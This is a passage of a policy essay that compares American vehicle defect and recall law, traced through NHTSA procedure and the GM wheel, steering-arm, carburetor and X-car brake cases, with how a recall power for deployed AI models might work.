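# What a recall power for deployed AI models could learn from vehicle defect law

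## How American vehicle recalls work, and what a deployed AI model is

In the United States, a vehicle recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it free of charge. The car does not have to go back to the factory, and its owner often keeps driving it until a dealer can repair it. Withdrawal is a harsher measure that takes a product out of service for some users or all. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, oversees recalls and can order one even when the manufacturer denies that a defect exists.

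AI developers, like carmakers, release products before anyone knows all their faults. If outsiders find a fault they consider dangerous and the developer disagrees, somebody has to decide what counts as proof and what the developer owes the people already using the model. Carmakers, regulators and judges have disputed the equivalent questions about cars since the 1960s.

### Sale first, defects afterwards

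Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the federal government writes minimum safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before manufacture, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Unlike a new medicine, a new car can be sold without a regulator's approval, so the government does much of its safety work on cars that people already own.

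The Act gives two grounds for a recall. One is breach of a safety standard, which the U.S. Code defines as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. Standards cover brakes, tires, lighting, seat belts and air bags, among other things, and a tester can usually check a vehicle against the written requirement. The other ground is a safety-related defect, for which there may be no written requirement. For example, a car can meet every standard in force and still have an accelerator that sticks.

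The statutory definition of a defect is nearly useless because it is circular. It says a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. Judges later noted the circularity and had to supply a meaning themselves.

Under the U.S. Code, "motor vehicle safety" means that a vehicle does not expose people to "unreasonable risk" of an accident caused by its design, construction or performance, or to unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. The definition includes "nonoperational safety", meaning the safety of a vehicle that nobody is driving. Most disputes are about the word "unreasonable". Congress did not require cars to be free of risk, but it did not say how much risk is too much.

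NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, a booklet for owners, adds that the problem must be one that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture, not just in one car. Its examples of safety defects include wheels that crack, air bags that deploy when they should not, and cooling fan blades that break and injure someone working on the engine. Faulty radios, body rust, heavy oil consumption and ordinary brake pad wear do not count as safety defects. Little in AI yet corresponds to a brake standard, so the defect ground for recall is more useful to study.

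### From a warning to a free repair

For the Act's first eight years, the Secretary of Transportation could make a manufacturer write to owners about a defect, but the manufacturer decided whether to pay for the repair. The Senate voted to require free repairs in 1969, then dropped the requirement in negotiations with the House in return for the industry's promise to pay anyway.

Manufacturers mostly kept the promise to pay for repairs, with two large exceptions. In November 1971 NHTSA declared that heaters in all Chevrolet Corvairs of model years 1960 to 1968 leaked poisonous fumes into the passenger compartment. The manufacturer left the 680,000 owners to pay $150 to $200 each for the repair. A year later Volkswagen refused to pay for defective windshield wipers on about 3.7 million vehicles, and it had the names of only 220,000 of the owners.

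President Gerald Ford signed the remedy into law in October 1974 and announced in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) that certain defective vehicles would now be fixed without charge. The White House file on the bill includes the Senate Commerce Committee's report of May 1973, which gives figures supporting the change. When the manufacturer paid, about 75% of the owners who received a notice had the vehicle inspected and, if necessary, repaired. In the Corvair recall, where the manufacturer did not pay, 7.6% responded. The comparison is rough, since some of those Corvairs were more than ten years old and their owners may have cared less about them, but age alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

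The U.S. Code now lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair a defective vehicle, replace it with an equivalent, or refund the price less depreciation. The Code's definition of "adequate repair" excludes any repair that substantially impairs the vehicle's operation, so a carmaker could not fix a dangerous engine by making the car barely able to move.

### From complaint to court

Manufacturers must report and remedy the safety defects they find, and most recalls start that way, but contested recalls usually start with drivers' complaints. The Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), the part of NHTSA that gathers and tests evidence of defects, receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). It also reviews the warranty data, field reports and claims of death or injury that manufacturers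 must submit. Any interested person can also petition for a defect order. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 120 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish the reasons for a denial.

A few incidents can be enough to trigger an investigation if they are severe, because ODI has no fixed threshold for the number of complaints. Its screeners place each suspected problem on a grid of severity and frequency. Frequency is a rate adjusted for factors such as the number of vehicles on the road, and severity depends partly on whether a typical driver would notice the fault coming. In the generic version of the grid that NHTSA published, a fault that can kill with little or no warning rates as a middling concern at the lowest of five frequency levels and a high one at the next level up. A fault that causes only minor injuries reaches the middling rating only at the highest level.

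The first formal stage is the preliminary evaluation. ODI sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical documents and records of complaints, crashes and claims, then analyses the response. The manufacturer can also give its view of the alleged defect at this stage. If the question is still open, ODI moves to a more detailed engineering analysis, with inspections, laboratory tests and surveys. During this analysis, investigators may also ask other manufacturers for figures on comparable vehicles to find out whether the suspect car is worse than its rivals.

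An investigator who concludes that there is a defect may have to persuade a panel of experts from across the agency before ODI sends the manufacturer a recall request letter. The manufacturer can refuse the request.

After a refusal, the agency can use its formal powers, starting with an initial decision, which is a provisional finding of a defect. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires the Secretary, whose role NHTSA performs, to give the manufacturer the information behind the finding and to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The manufacturer can then argue, in writing or at a public meeting, that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. Any other interested person can present arguments in the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' rule on *Initial determinations and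 public meetings*, the agency keeps a transcript of any meeting, but nobody may cross-examine the witnesses.

The agency can make a final decision only after hearing these arguments. If it finds a defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to provide a remedy. If it closes the case without a finding, the Code of Federal Regulations' rule on *Final decisions* requires it to publish a notice.

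A manufacturer that still refuses can challenge the order in a federal district court, and the Attorney General can sue there to enforce it. The government must in effect prove the defect again, because the judge does not have to defer to NHTSA's finding. NHTSA tells owners that it bears the burden of proof and that its evidence must outweigh the manufacturer's in the court's opinion.

The Senate's 1973 bill, printed in the White House file, would instead have sent appeals straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court would have had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, which is closer to how American courts commonly treat agencies' findings. The final law gave manufacturers a much better chance to contest the facts, and it gave ODI a reason to prepare every serious investigation as if it would go to trial.

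People go on driving the cars while a case is in court. During that time, the agency can order a provisional notification under the U.S. Code's section on *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*. Owners then learn that the government has found a defect, on what basis, and that the manufacturer disputes the finding.

### How often it comes to an order

Almost never. NHTSA calls a recall "influenced" when the manufacturer starts it at the agency's urging, during or after an investigation, and "uninfluenced" otherwise. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives the latest count, with the number of vehicles and items of equipment in brackets:

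| Recalls in 2025 | Safety defect | Breach of a standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenced | 626 (9.7m) | 248 (5.8m) | 874 (15.5m) |
| Influenced | 101 (13.7m) | 22 (2.1m) | 123 (15.8m) |
| Total | 727 (23.4m) | 270 (7.8m) | 997 (31.3m) |

In 2025, manufacturers began 88% of recalls without pressure from the agency, but the 12% that the agency influenced covered slightly more than half of all recalled units. For defects alone, that share was 58%. The agency's pressure therefore affected far more units than the number of influenced recalls suggests. This may not hold in other years, because the number of influenced recalls in 2025 was the highest since 2014, up from only 47 in 2024.

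The remaining recalls, called "uninfluenced," are probably less spontaneous than that word suggests. NHTSA wrote in 2020 that manufacturers often launch recalls after informal discussions with its staff, which spares both sides a formal investigation. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations.

NHTSA did not order any of the 2025 recalls. On April 29, 2026, it issued its first recall order in decades, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The order covered replacement air bag inflators from a Chinese company known as DTN. The inflators had apparently reached American used cars through illegal imports, and NHTSA knew of twelve that had ruptured and thrown metal fragments at drivers. The agency skipped the preliminary evaluation, allowed 15 days for public comment, and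 issued the final order a little over six months after opening the engineering analysis.

The case is a poor example of an ordinary recall. DTN denied that its inflators were in American vehicles, and there was no list of the cars that had them. NHTSA concedes on its *What to Know* page about the inflators that "a traditional recall is unlikely". The order's practical effect is to ban importing or selling the part.

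Established manufacturers tend to give in sooner. Sidley notes that even cases that reach an initial decision have typically ended in a voluntary recall or some other settlement. *What Do the Takata Recalls Really Mean?*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, describes one such case. In October 2001, NHTSA made an initial decision against certain Firestone tires fitted to sport utility vehicles, and Firestone announced a recall less than two weeks later. The few companies that went to court have mostly lost. In an undated article from the period of the Takata air bag dispute, the motoring site Carscoops counted ten recall disputes that had reached court. NHTSA won eight and lost the two most recent, in 1987 and 1998. Ten cases over more than four decades is a small sample, and presumably the agency litigated only those it thought strong.

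### What a developer deploys

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a computer uses them to calculate a response to whatever the user types. People rarely use the weights alone. A deployed model also includes the safeguards and settings that apply when people outside the developer use it, and a dangerous fault could lie in the weights, the safeguards or the settings.

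Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as a filter that screens questions and answers, or a rule that only approved customers may use a certain ability. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

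The settings include standing instructions the model receives before the user's text, limits on how much computing it may use for an answer, and permissions to use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Other companies often build products on a developer's model and add their own instructions and tools, so the same weights can be harmless in one product and risky in another, just as an engine can be safe in one car and overheat in another.

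Models are also far easier than cars to change after release. A developer may issue several versions under one product name, or alter a filter overnight without changing the weights. If a new version turns out worse, the developer can return users to an earlier one (a rollback), provided it has kept that version ready to run.

The developer's control over this depends on where the weights are. With hosted access, they stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer can change the model for everyone at once or shut off a single account, a kind of control Volkswagen did not have over its cars in 1972. The developer also usually has some way to contact its direct customers.

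Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Users can alter the model and share copies, and with modest further training they can often remove the refusals that the developer put in. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but the old copies still work, and the developer has no full list of who holds them.

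## General Motors wheels and steering arms: how courts defined a safety defect

The federal appeals court in Washington gave "defect" and "unreasonable risk" a working meaning in three cases between 1975 and 1977. General Motors (GM) was the manufacturer in all three. The disputed parts were a truck wheel, a steering component called a pitman arm, and a carburetor, so lawyers cite the decisions as Wheels, Pitman Arms and Carburetors. The free-repair rule of 1974 came too late to apply to any of them, so GM spent years resisting only a duty to write to owners. Owners who got a letter would presumably have expected a free repair too.

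### Broken wheels and a count of 53

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) traced the first dispute to the Kelsey-Hayes three-piece disc wheel, which GM began offering as an option on its three-quarter-ton pickup trucks in the fall of 1959. Owners could change a tire on it without going to a service station, and it was popular with people who mounted campers on their trucks. GM fitted 810,000 of the wheels to about 200,000 trucks before dropping the option at the end of the 1965 model year. Some of the wheels cracked and broke apart on the road, which could make the tire come off and the driver lose control.

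In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident in which a broken wheel had led to an injury. The National Highway Safety Bureau, NHTSA's predecessor, began to investigate. GM said its records showed 53 failures and blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The agency's engineers disagreed. By their count, 96% of the known failures happened under loads that the wheel should have withstood according to GM's own figures.

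GM wrote to 280,000 owners in May 1969 to warn them about overloading. In October it agreed to replace the wheels free on the 50,000 or so trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, and the agency closed the case while keeping the right to act again. Nader then sued over the remaining 150,000 "plain" trucks. A judge told the agency to finish investigating them, and the agency found 98 wheel failures among them. In November 1970 it ordered GM to send defect notices to every owner whose wheels the company had not already replaced. GM sued the same day to overturn the order, and the government sued two days later to enforce it.

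The government now had to prove its case to a judge from scratch, and 53 failures among 810,000 wheels would have looked like weak evidence. GM's files turned out to hold 2,361 reports of failures, of which the company had verified only 153. As the trial judge understood GM's procedure, an investigator from the company had to see the broken wheel to verify a failure (Gasch, 1974, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*). Many owners had thrown theirs away.

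So the government asked owners for affidavits, which are sworn written statements. A statistician, Gary Koch, chose whom to ask by drawing a random sample from the 1,319 owners whom GM had identified as reporting failures. With some help from Nader's side, government staff collected 160 affidavits describing 436 failures. Koch projected that if they had asked everyone on the lists held by GM and the agency, 707 owners would have sworn to 1,503 failures.

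GM's statistician replied that owners might misremember and that the staff who helped them write their statements might be biased. He did not challenge the projection method, and Gasch found nothing to suggest that any statement was false. GM had also conceded in its court papers that "a significant number of wheels failed". The projection covers only people who had complained to somebody, so the true total was probably higher. Even so, 1,503 failures is about one wheel in 540. The journalist Judith Miller, in *That GM Wheel* (1974), reported many accidents and several injuries but no deaths.

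### Three definitions of a defect

With the count largely settled, the parties fought over whether it mattered why the wheels had broken. The government's lawyers argued that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. GM, which Miller says scorned this as the "numbers" theory, argued that only failures in trucks operated within its specifications counted. Gasch sided with the government in June 1974. A year later the appeals court rejected both definitions and wrote its own. Leventhal held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and poor maintenance that a manufacturer should reasonably foresee.

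| Load on the wheel | Government | GM | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within GM's limits | Failure counts | Failure counts | Failure counts |
| Over the limits, but foreseeably so | Failure counts | Does not count | Failure counts |
| Far beyond anything GM could foresee | Failure counts | Does not count | Does not count, if GM proves it |

GM's own statements had weakened its position on the middle row. One of its lawyers had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and a vice-president had said that GM designed the wheel to take a reasonable overload of 15%. Leventhal also drew on the 1966 Senate hearings, where one senator had wanted to protect even the "lackadaisical" owner who neglects maintenance and lets the tire pressure drop. Leventhal reasoned that a law meant to prevent accidents could not assume that everyone follows the owner's manual.

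The government's definition, by contrast, was too broad. Tires wear out and bulbs burn out in large numbers, and nobody thinks them defective for that. Leventhal wrote that it would not be sensible to call a wheel defective because it collapsed under four times its specified load, if that was also twice the load anyone could realistically expect. He also pointed out that the theory came from the government's trial lawyers, while the agency had based its order on failures under loads below the wheel's stated strength.

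A "significant" number of failures need not be large. Leventhal defined it in a footnote as a "non-de minimus" number, meaning more than a trivial one, and added that it normally would not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. A court should consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how much the safe operation of the vehicle depends on the part. He did not say how to weigh these factors. A failure rate that would be trivial for a door handle could presumably be significant for a wheel.

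The government could prove a defect without finding out what was wrong with the metal. The statutory definition includes a defect in "performance", a word that the House of Representatives added to a Senate bill concerned with mistakes in design or manufacture, and Leventhal concluded that a part's record on the road could be enough to show a defect. This mattered because the engineering evidence was suggestive but disputed. Gasch noted that GM had offered owners a different 15-inch wheel with the same rated load and described it as having a greater safety factor. GM had also fitted 311,000 similar three-piece wheels made by hot rolling instead of cold rolling, and reportedly few if any of those had failed at the rim. Both comparisons point to a fault in the original wheel, but neither court's definition required the judges to decide whether there was one.

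The definition also allows for different kinds of user. Police drivers treat a car more roughly than families do, so a part that fails in police cars might be defective in those cars but acceptable in the same model driven by other people. Leventhal put the burden on the manufacturer to prove that failures were confined to one distinct type of use. If it did, a court could limit the finding and the notices to that group.

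### Who has to explain the failures

If the cause of a failure matters, somebody has to prove it. Gasch had worried that under any rule but its own, the government would have to prove that each broken wheel had never been overloaded, which would be nearly impossible years later. Leventhal addressed this with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court draws from proven facts unless the other side disproves it.

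The government must first show a significant number of failures and rule out age and ordinary wear. For a part designed to last as long as the vehicle, as these wheels were, the number of failures alone meets both requirements. For a part that owners expect to replace, the government must show that a significant number failed before their normal replacement age or mileage. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal operation. This gives the government a prima facie case, which means it wins unless the manufacturer answers.

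The manufacturer can respond by disputing the number of failures or by proving gross abuse, which means misuse or neglect that it could not reasonably have foreseen. To prove gross abuse, it has to persuade the judge, not just raise a doubt. Proving that some owners abused their trucks does not help if a significant number of other failures remain unexplained.

Although all of this favored the government, it lost the judgment it had won from Gasch. He had granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is allowed only if the parties do not dispute any fact that matters to the outcome. The government's lawyers had not asked owners about their loads because they believed the cause of the failures was irrelevant, but some owners mentioned their loads anyway. GM rated trucks with these wheels at a total weight of 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, depending on the tires, and one owner put his loaded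 truck at 9,700. More than 100 of the 160 trucks had carried campers. GM had produced no evidence of its own about the loads on the failed wheels, but the government's papers raised the possibility of gross abuse, and Leventhal held that GM was entitled to a trial on that question.

GM might well have lost that trial. A metal plate on every truck gave its maximum weight as 7,500 pounds. The weight chart in the owner's manual had no entry for the 15-inch wheels, and the only relevant figures were in a table about tire inflation. An owner who multiplied the 1,800 pounds listed there for one tire by four would get 7,200 pounds, but the truck's real limit was 6,000. More than 40 of the 160 owners believed the limit was 7,500, and some had heard that from GM's dealers. Chevrolet's 1965 brochure showed one of these pickups carrying a large camper and towing a motorboat.

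What a manufacturer should foresee therefore depends partly on what it has told its customers, which would also matter in deciding whether jailbreaks are foreseeable misuse of an AI model. But no judge decided how much weight was too much for these trucks. Leventhal gave 12,000 pounds as an example of a load that GM could not have foreseen, which left unresolved the loads between that and the 7,500 pounds on the plate. According to NHTSA's *Enforcement Litigation*, an undated memorandum on the agency's early court cases, GM settled after the appeal and recalled the wheels. This is probably the recall listed as *Wheels:3 piece*, which GM reported in November 1975 for 123,170 vehicles.

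### Why GM's warning letters did not count

GM's second defense was that it had already warned owners. In a letter of May 1969, it told them of "a serious safety risk" in the wheels, described how the wheels could break apart, and urged anyone with a camper or a heavy special body to replace them. GM argued that after such a warning the government should have to prove a defect using only trucks that nobody had overloaded.

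Leventhal rejected this because the Act required a clear description of the defect, and GM had only warned owners about a way of using the truck, without admitting that there was a defect. If the government proved its case, owners needed to know that the wheels lacked an adequate margin of safety on every truck that had them.

The letters could also mislead. In May, GM recommended action if the truck had carried excessive loads "for any substantial period of time", so an owner could conclude that a short overload was harmless. Four months later, GM told the agency that a brief overload could start a crack and the wheel might then fail under a proper load. In October, GM offered free replacements only for trucks with campers or special bodies, and owners of plain trucks could assume theirs were safe.

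Officials had helped draft the May letter and already believed the wheels were defective. They did not insist that the letter say so because they wanted some warning to reach owners before the summer camping season. This was a reasonable compromise for a few months, but GM was still relying on the letter in court five years later. NHTSA learned from owners' reactions which notices got people to bring their vehicles in, and in 1973 it adopted rules that required manufacturers to state that a safety defect exists and barred them from implying otherwise.

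The response to the October offer was poor. By May 1974, more than four years later, GM had replaced about 66,000 of the roughly 200,000 wheels it had offered to replace free on 50,000 trucks, or about a third. Some of the trucks had no doubt been scrapped by then, but an offer made "as a matter of customer relations", as GM described it to the agency, gave owners little reason to hurry.

### Steering arms and the forecast of two injuries

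In the wheels case, GM had accepted that a breaking wheel was dangerous but denied that the wheel was defective. In the next case, which concerned a steering part called the pitman arm, GM accepted that the part was defective but denied that its failure was dangerous. The pitman arm converts the rotation of the steering shaft into the sideways movement that turns the front wheels. If it breaks, the driver cannot steer. GM had used one design of arm in the 284,456 Cadillacs it made for the 1959 and 1960 model years, and in 1972 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, passed complaints about it to NHTSA.

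The best evidence of a defect was the sales of replacement parts. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for these cars, compared with 4,519 for the models from the previous two years and 4,423 for those from the following two. Gasch (1974), in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, gave the replacement rates as 9.3%, 1.7% and 1.5%. GM objected that it had sold the arms to dealers, who might have fitted them for other reasons, such as accident damage or poor lubrication. Gasch doubted that dealers had bought the parts "to sit on their shelves" and did not believe the other reasons could explain so large a difference. Tests also showed that the arm could fail from metal fatigue after many parking and turning maneuvers. GM did not contest the defect on appeal.

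GM did contest the danger. It had measured the load on the arm at more than 2,200 pounds in ordinary parking and at roughly 1,000 pounds or less in faster driving, even over potholes. Its experts reasoned that a cracked arm would nearly always break during parking, because the load was greater then than on the road. At that speed, the driver could brake. GM knew of no injury in the 24 billion miles the cars had covered.

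The government's metallurgist disagreed, testifying that a hard turn could leave an arm hanging on by a small piece of metal, which a much lighter load might break later. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) describes a similar failure reported by a government witness, Karen Arbuckle. She was turning right at 10 to 15 miles an hour when the steering of her 1960 Cadillac failed, and the car ran diagonally across the road into the opposite curb. She met no oncoming traffic and was not hurt. In a test with an arm rigged to separate, a car turning at only 5 miles an hour entered the opposing lane in just over a second. An expert estimated that a typical driver making a U-turn at that speed would take more than 1.6 seconds to start braking.

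GM's main answer was a risk analysis by Alan Tetelman, an expert on how materials fracture. He estimated future harm by multiplying the number of steering arms still to fail by the chance that a failure causes an accident and by the average severity of such an accident.

Tetelman estimated the number of failures from a survey of 613 owners, 17 of whom said that a steering arm had broken. About 43,400 of the cars were still in use, with about three years of life left on average, and he projected about 250 more failures. He estimated the chance of an accident from GM's complaint file. GM had confirmed 64 arm failures out of 158 complaints, and two of the 64 had involved accidents, both minor. At that rate, 250 failures would lead to about eight accidents. He estimated severity from Texas police reports of accidents blamed on steering defects, adjusted to speeds below 10 miles an hour, and predicted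 one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury, and a less than 1% chance of a single death.

Gasch, who tried the case without a jury, found for GM in April 1975. The D.C. Circuit reversed him two years later in an unsigned opinion of a few sentences. The majority relied on three undisputed facts: GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for neighboring ones, arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver whose arm fails loses control of the car. The court held that these facts demonstrate an "unreasonable risk of accidents" and that the government should have won without a trial.

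The majority did not mention Tetelman's forecast. The most likely explanation is that the statute treats the risk of an accident separately from the risk of injury in one, so even an accurate forecast could be irrelevant. A car that nobody can steer poses a risk of an accident whether or not anyone has been hurt. The sales figures showed that the failure was common, and the consequence for the driver was obvious.

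### Leventhal's dissent and the missing data

Judge Leventhal agreed that the ruling for GM could not stand, but he thought his two colleagues had gone too far. In a partial dissent from the D.C. Circuit's decision, he distinguished the occasional bad part, an ordinary hazard of driving, from a systematic fault in a whole class of cars. He thought proof of a systematic fault that leads to loss of steering should create a strong presumption of unreasonable risk. Early in the cars' life, that would be enough to enforce an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". But the manufacturer should have a chance to prove that the failures happen only where they do no harm.

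He described two ways to prove it. A manufacturer could show by testing and metallurgy that the part breaks only in safe conditions. Or it could rely on experience, if it had enough data to support a valid prediction of negligible risk. GM's 64 confirmed failures were far too few. It had sold about 22,000 more steering arms than expected from sales for neighboring models, and if even half of those replaced broken ones, its forecast rested on fewer than 1% of the failures. GM had not tried to show that the 64 were typical of the rest.

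Leventhal's dissent explains why the trial judge was wrong to count the lack of documented injuries in GM's favor. The judge had assumed that any injuries would be known, but nobody had looked for them. GM knew early on that an unusual number of arms were failing, and it could have asked its dealers and, through them, its customers what happened when one broke. Instead it relied on a shortage of complaints. Since manufacturers have the means to collect such data and the government often does not, Leventhal placed the burden of collecting it on them, and a company that fails to do so cannot cite the missing data as evidence of safety.

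Leventhal also took Arbuckle's accident more seriously than the trial judge had. GM had dismissed it as a single incident. Leventhal replied that when experts disagree about whether something can happen at all, one real case of it happening has special weight. One accident cannot show how often steering arms break above parking speed, but it is evidence against GM's theory that they practically never do.

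Leventhal's approach seems better reasoned than the majority's, and it would have allowed for the possibility that an alarming defect turns out to be harmless. It would also have taken longer, because he wanted a retrial, and most of the remaining Cadillacs would have been off the road by then.

### Carburetor fires

The third case tested whether a manufacturer could avoid a safety-defect finding by showing that most of the damage had already happened. GM had fitted about 375,000 Chevrolets and Buicks of model years 1965 and 1966 with carburetors that had a hole sealed by a small metal plug. If the plug came out, the pump sprayed gasoline into the engine compartment, where the ignition system could set it on fire. GM conceded that the carburetor was defective and that at least 665 engine fires had been reported.

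In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, the trial judge, Green (1976), described what happened to people whose cars caught fire. Serena Mangus could not at first undo her seat belt, and she hit her head jumping from her burning Buick. Catherine Roat's husband stopped on a bridge with her door against the railing, so they climbed out on the other side and stood by the freeway, trying to avoid traffic. Green held that a safety defect did not require a death or collision, because a fire under the hood is itself an accident. She ordered GM to notify owners and fined it $400,000, the maximum.

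On appeal, GM again offered forecasts. One employee predicted up to three more injuries. Another said that the plugs came loose as the metal slowly deformed, and that this process was nearly complete, so future failures would be "negligible". Judge Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, accepted the forecasts for the sake of argument but still ruled against GM, because some of the cars were certain to catch fire and even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was "unreasonably large" for a defect this dangerous.

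Wright's other reason was that a manufacturer would gain from every year of delay if it could win by pointing out that most of the failures were in the past. The agency had looked at the plugs around 1970 and decided not to order a notice, relying largely on GM's prediction that failures would fall. GM had forecast 43 failures for 1970 and 1971 together, but it later reported 167. The appeals court still sent the fine back for a hearing, because the law had been unsettled when GM refused the order and GM's decision to fight might have been reasonable.

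### Danger by category

NHTSA drew on these rulings in *Enforcement Litigation* to set out a broad "per se" theory, under which certain failures are safety defects by their nature, whatever the accident figures. They include the failure of a critical part or a major control system, a fire, and anything that suddenly moves the driver away from the controls. The agency won two more cases on this basis, both against Ford. One concerned seat backs that collapsed, and the other, *United States v. Ford* (Judge Smith, 1978), concerned windshield wipers that failed.

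The agency defended the theory largely on practical grounds. Police officers are not trained to spot defects, and after a bad crash it is often unclear whether a part broke before the impact or because of it. Owners repair the car and throw away the evidence. At trial, the government might have to call every owner, mechanic and doctor, which would amount to trying hundreds of injury claims to get one notice sent. A manufacturer's risk analysis starts from the reported accidents, so it has the same gaps and tends to underestimate the risk.

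These are good reasons not to require proof of deaths or injuries, but weaker reasons to refuse to hear contrary evidence. NHTSA somewhat overstated its victory when it wrote that the appeals court had endorsed the per se theory. Green used the phrase, but the appeals judges did not adopt it in either case, and Wright tied his conclusion to the facts before him. Ten years later, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about brakes, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for GM and narrowed these rules. It described loss of control as "presumptively" an unreasonable risk, which is closer to Leventhal's dissent.

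NHTSA still relied on the Wheels and Pitman Arms decisions in its 2016 guidance on new vehicle technologies, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Autonomous Vehicles*.

### What "common sense" leaves undecided

In all three cases the judges said they were applying common sense. The phrase comes from Senator Magnuson, who chaired the committee handling the 1966 bill. He told a hearing that the word "unreasonable" was included in the hope that "there will be some commonsense applied to this". The senators were discussing safety standards for new cars. Gasch extended the idea to the whole Act, and Leventhal then described it in the wheels case as a balance between safety benefits and economic cost.

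The courts did not weigh the cost of a repair against the harm it would prevent in any of the three appeals decisions. In the wheels case, the court mentioned cost only to explain why a manufacturer need not build tires that never wear out. Wright kept cost to that role. When GM argued that a tiny risk did not justify the expense, he answered that the court was not asking for a perfect car at any price, only for a letter about a part that GM had assembled badly. That answer was easier to give before manufacturers had to make repairs for free. Now the same reasoning could require a manufacturer to spend a great deal to prevent very little harm.

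The judges gave no minimum failure rate either. The projected wheel failure rate was about one in 540, and the reported engine fire rate was about one car in 560. Both counted as a significant number of failures, but GM had admitted this in each case, so no court had to set a threshold. Common sense also helps more with some defects than with others. Most people would agree at once that a car is unsafe if it catches fire or cannot be steered, but they might disagree about a fault that is dangerous only in certain conditions or that a careful driver could manage. For those faults, the three decisions offer little guidance beyond the list of factors in Leventhal's footnote.

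Old products are also harder to judge, because the risk shrinks as they leave the road. In a footnote to his dissent in the steering-arm case, Leventhal observed that the total cost of repairs shrinks at the same rate, so the balance between risk and cost stays much the same. The cost of tracing the remaining owners may not fall as fast, and for a cheap part like a pitman arm it could be significant compared with the cost of the repair. Wright's reasoning seems to require notice as long as at least one more fire is certain. Neither judge said how small the risk must become before notice is no longer worthwhile.

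## General Motors X-car brakes: how the government lost

In the wheel, steering-arm and carburetor cases, GM admitted that parts had failed but disputed either the cause or the danger. In the X-car case, it denied that anything had failed. Drivers said the back of the car swung around when they braked, sometimes until the car faced backward. NHTSA collected more than 4,000 such complaints but still lost, first before a trial judge in 1987 and then in the D.C. Circuit in 1988.

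"X-car" was GM's internal name for the body shared by the Chevrolet Citation, Pontiac Phoenix, Oldsmobile Omega and Buick Skylark. These were the company's first high-volume cars with front-wheel drive and an engine mounted sideways. They went on sale in April 1979, and GM sold about 1.1 million for the 1980 model year.

### What a locked wheel does

A tire has limited grip on the road. If the driver brakes harder than that grip allows, the wheel locks, meaning it stops turning and skids. A car with locked front wheels cannot be steered and tends to slide straight ahead. If the rear wheels lock first, a small sideways force can start the car rotating, and it may spin unless the driver corrects it.

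Rear lock-up does have the advantage of a shorter stop. According to trial judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's 1987 opinion, an X-car braking from 30 miles an hour on a slippery surface needed 67 feet to stop with its rear wheels locked and 84 feet with its front wheels locked.

Ideally all four wheels would reach the limit of their grip together. No fixed design can do this on every stop, because weight shifts forward as a car slows, and the load, the tires and the road surface all vary. Engineers therefore had to choose which end would usually lock first. The federal brake standard of 1976 required short stopping distances, mostly with the car fully loaded, and set no order in which the wheels should lock. That encouraged designs whose rear wheels locked first when the car was lightly loaded. European regulators accepted somewhat longer stops and limited rear-first locking.

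A skid is much weaker evidence of a defect than a broken wheel. Sound wheels rarely break in ordinary use, but brakes in perfect order will lock the wheels if the driver presses hard enough on a wet road. The government therefore had to allege that the X-car's rear wheels locked "prematurely", meaning sooner than a driver would reasonably expect. Jackson noted that the word had no scientific meaning. To win, the government had to show that the skids would not have happened in a sound car.

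### Two partial recalls and a lawsuit

NHTSA received its first complaint about the brakes in July 1979 and opened an engineering analysis that November. The agency aimed to finish such analyses within six months, but this one took 19, according to *Department Of Transportation's Investigation Of Rear Brake Lockup Problems* (1983), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. In the first 13 months, investigators did essentially nothing except write to GM for basic information. They took six months to send that letter, though under their guidelines they should have sent it within two weeks.

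By June 1981 the agency had 212 complaints, 58 of them involving accidents. It searched its computer records and found 54 more about the X-car and none about any other front-wheel-drive car. The agency opened a formal investigation on July 2 and four days later urged GM to commit to a remedy within five working days. GM agreed to recall 47,371 cars with manual transmissions.

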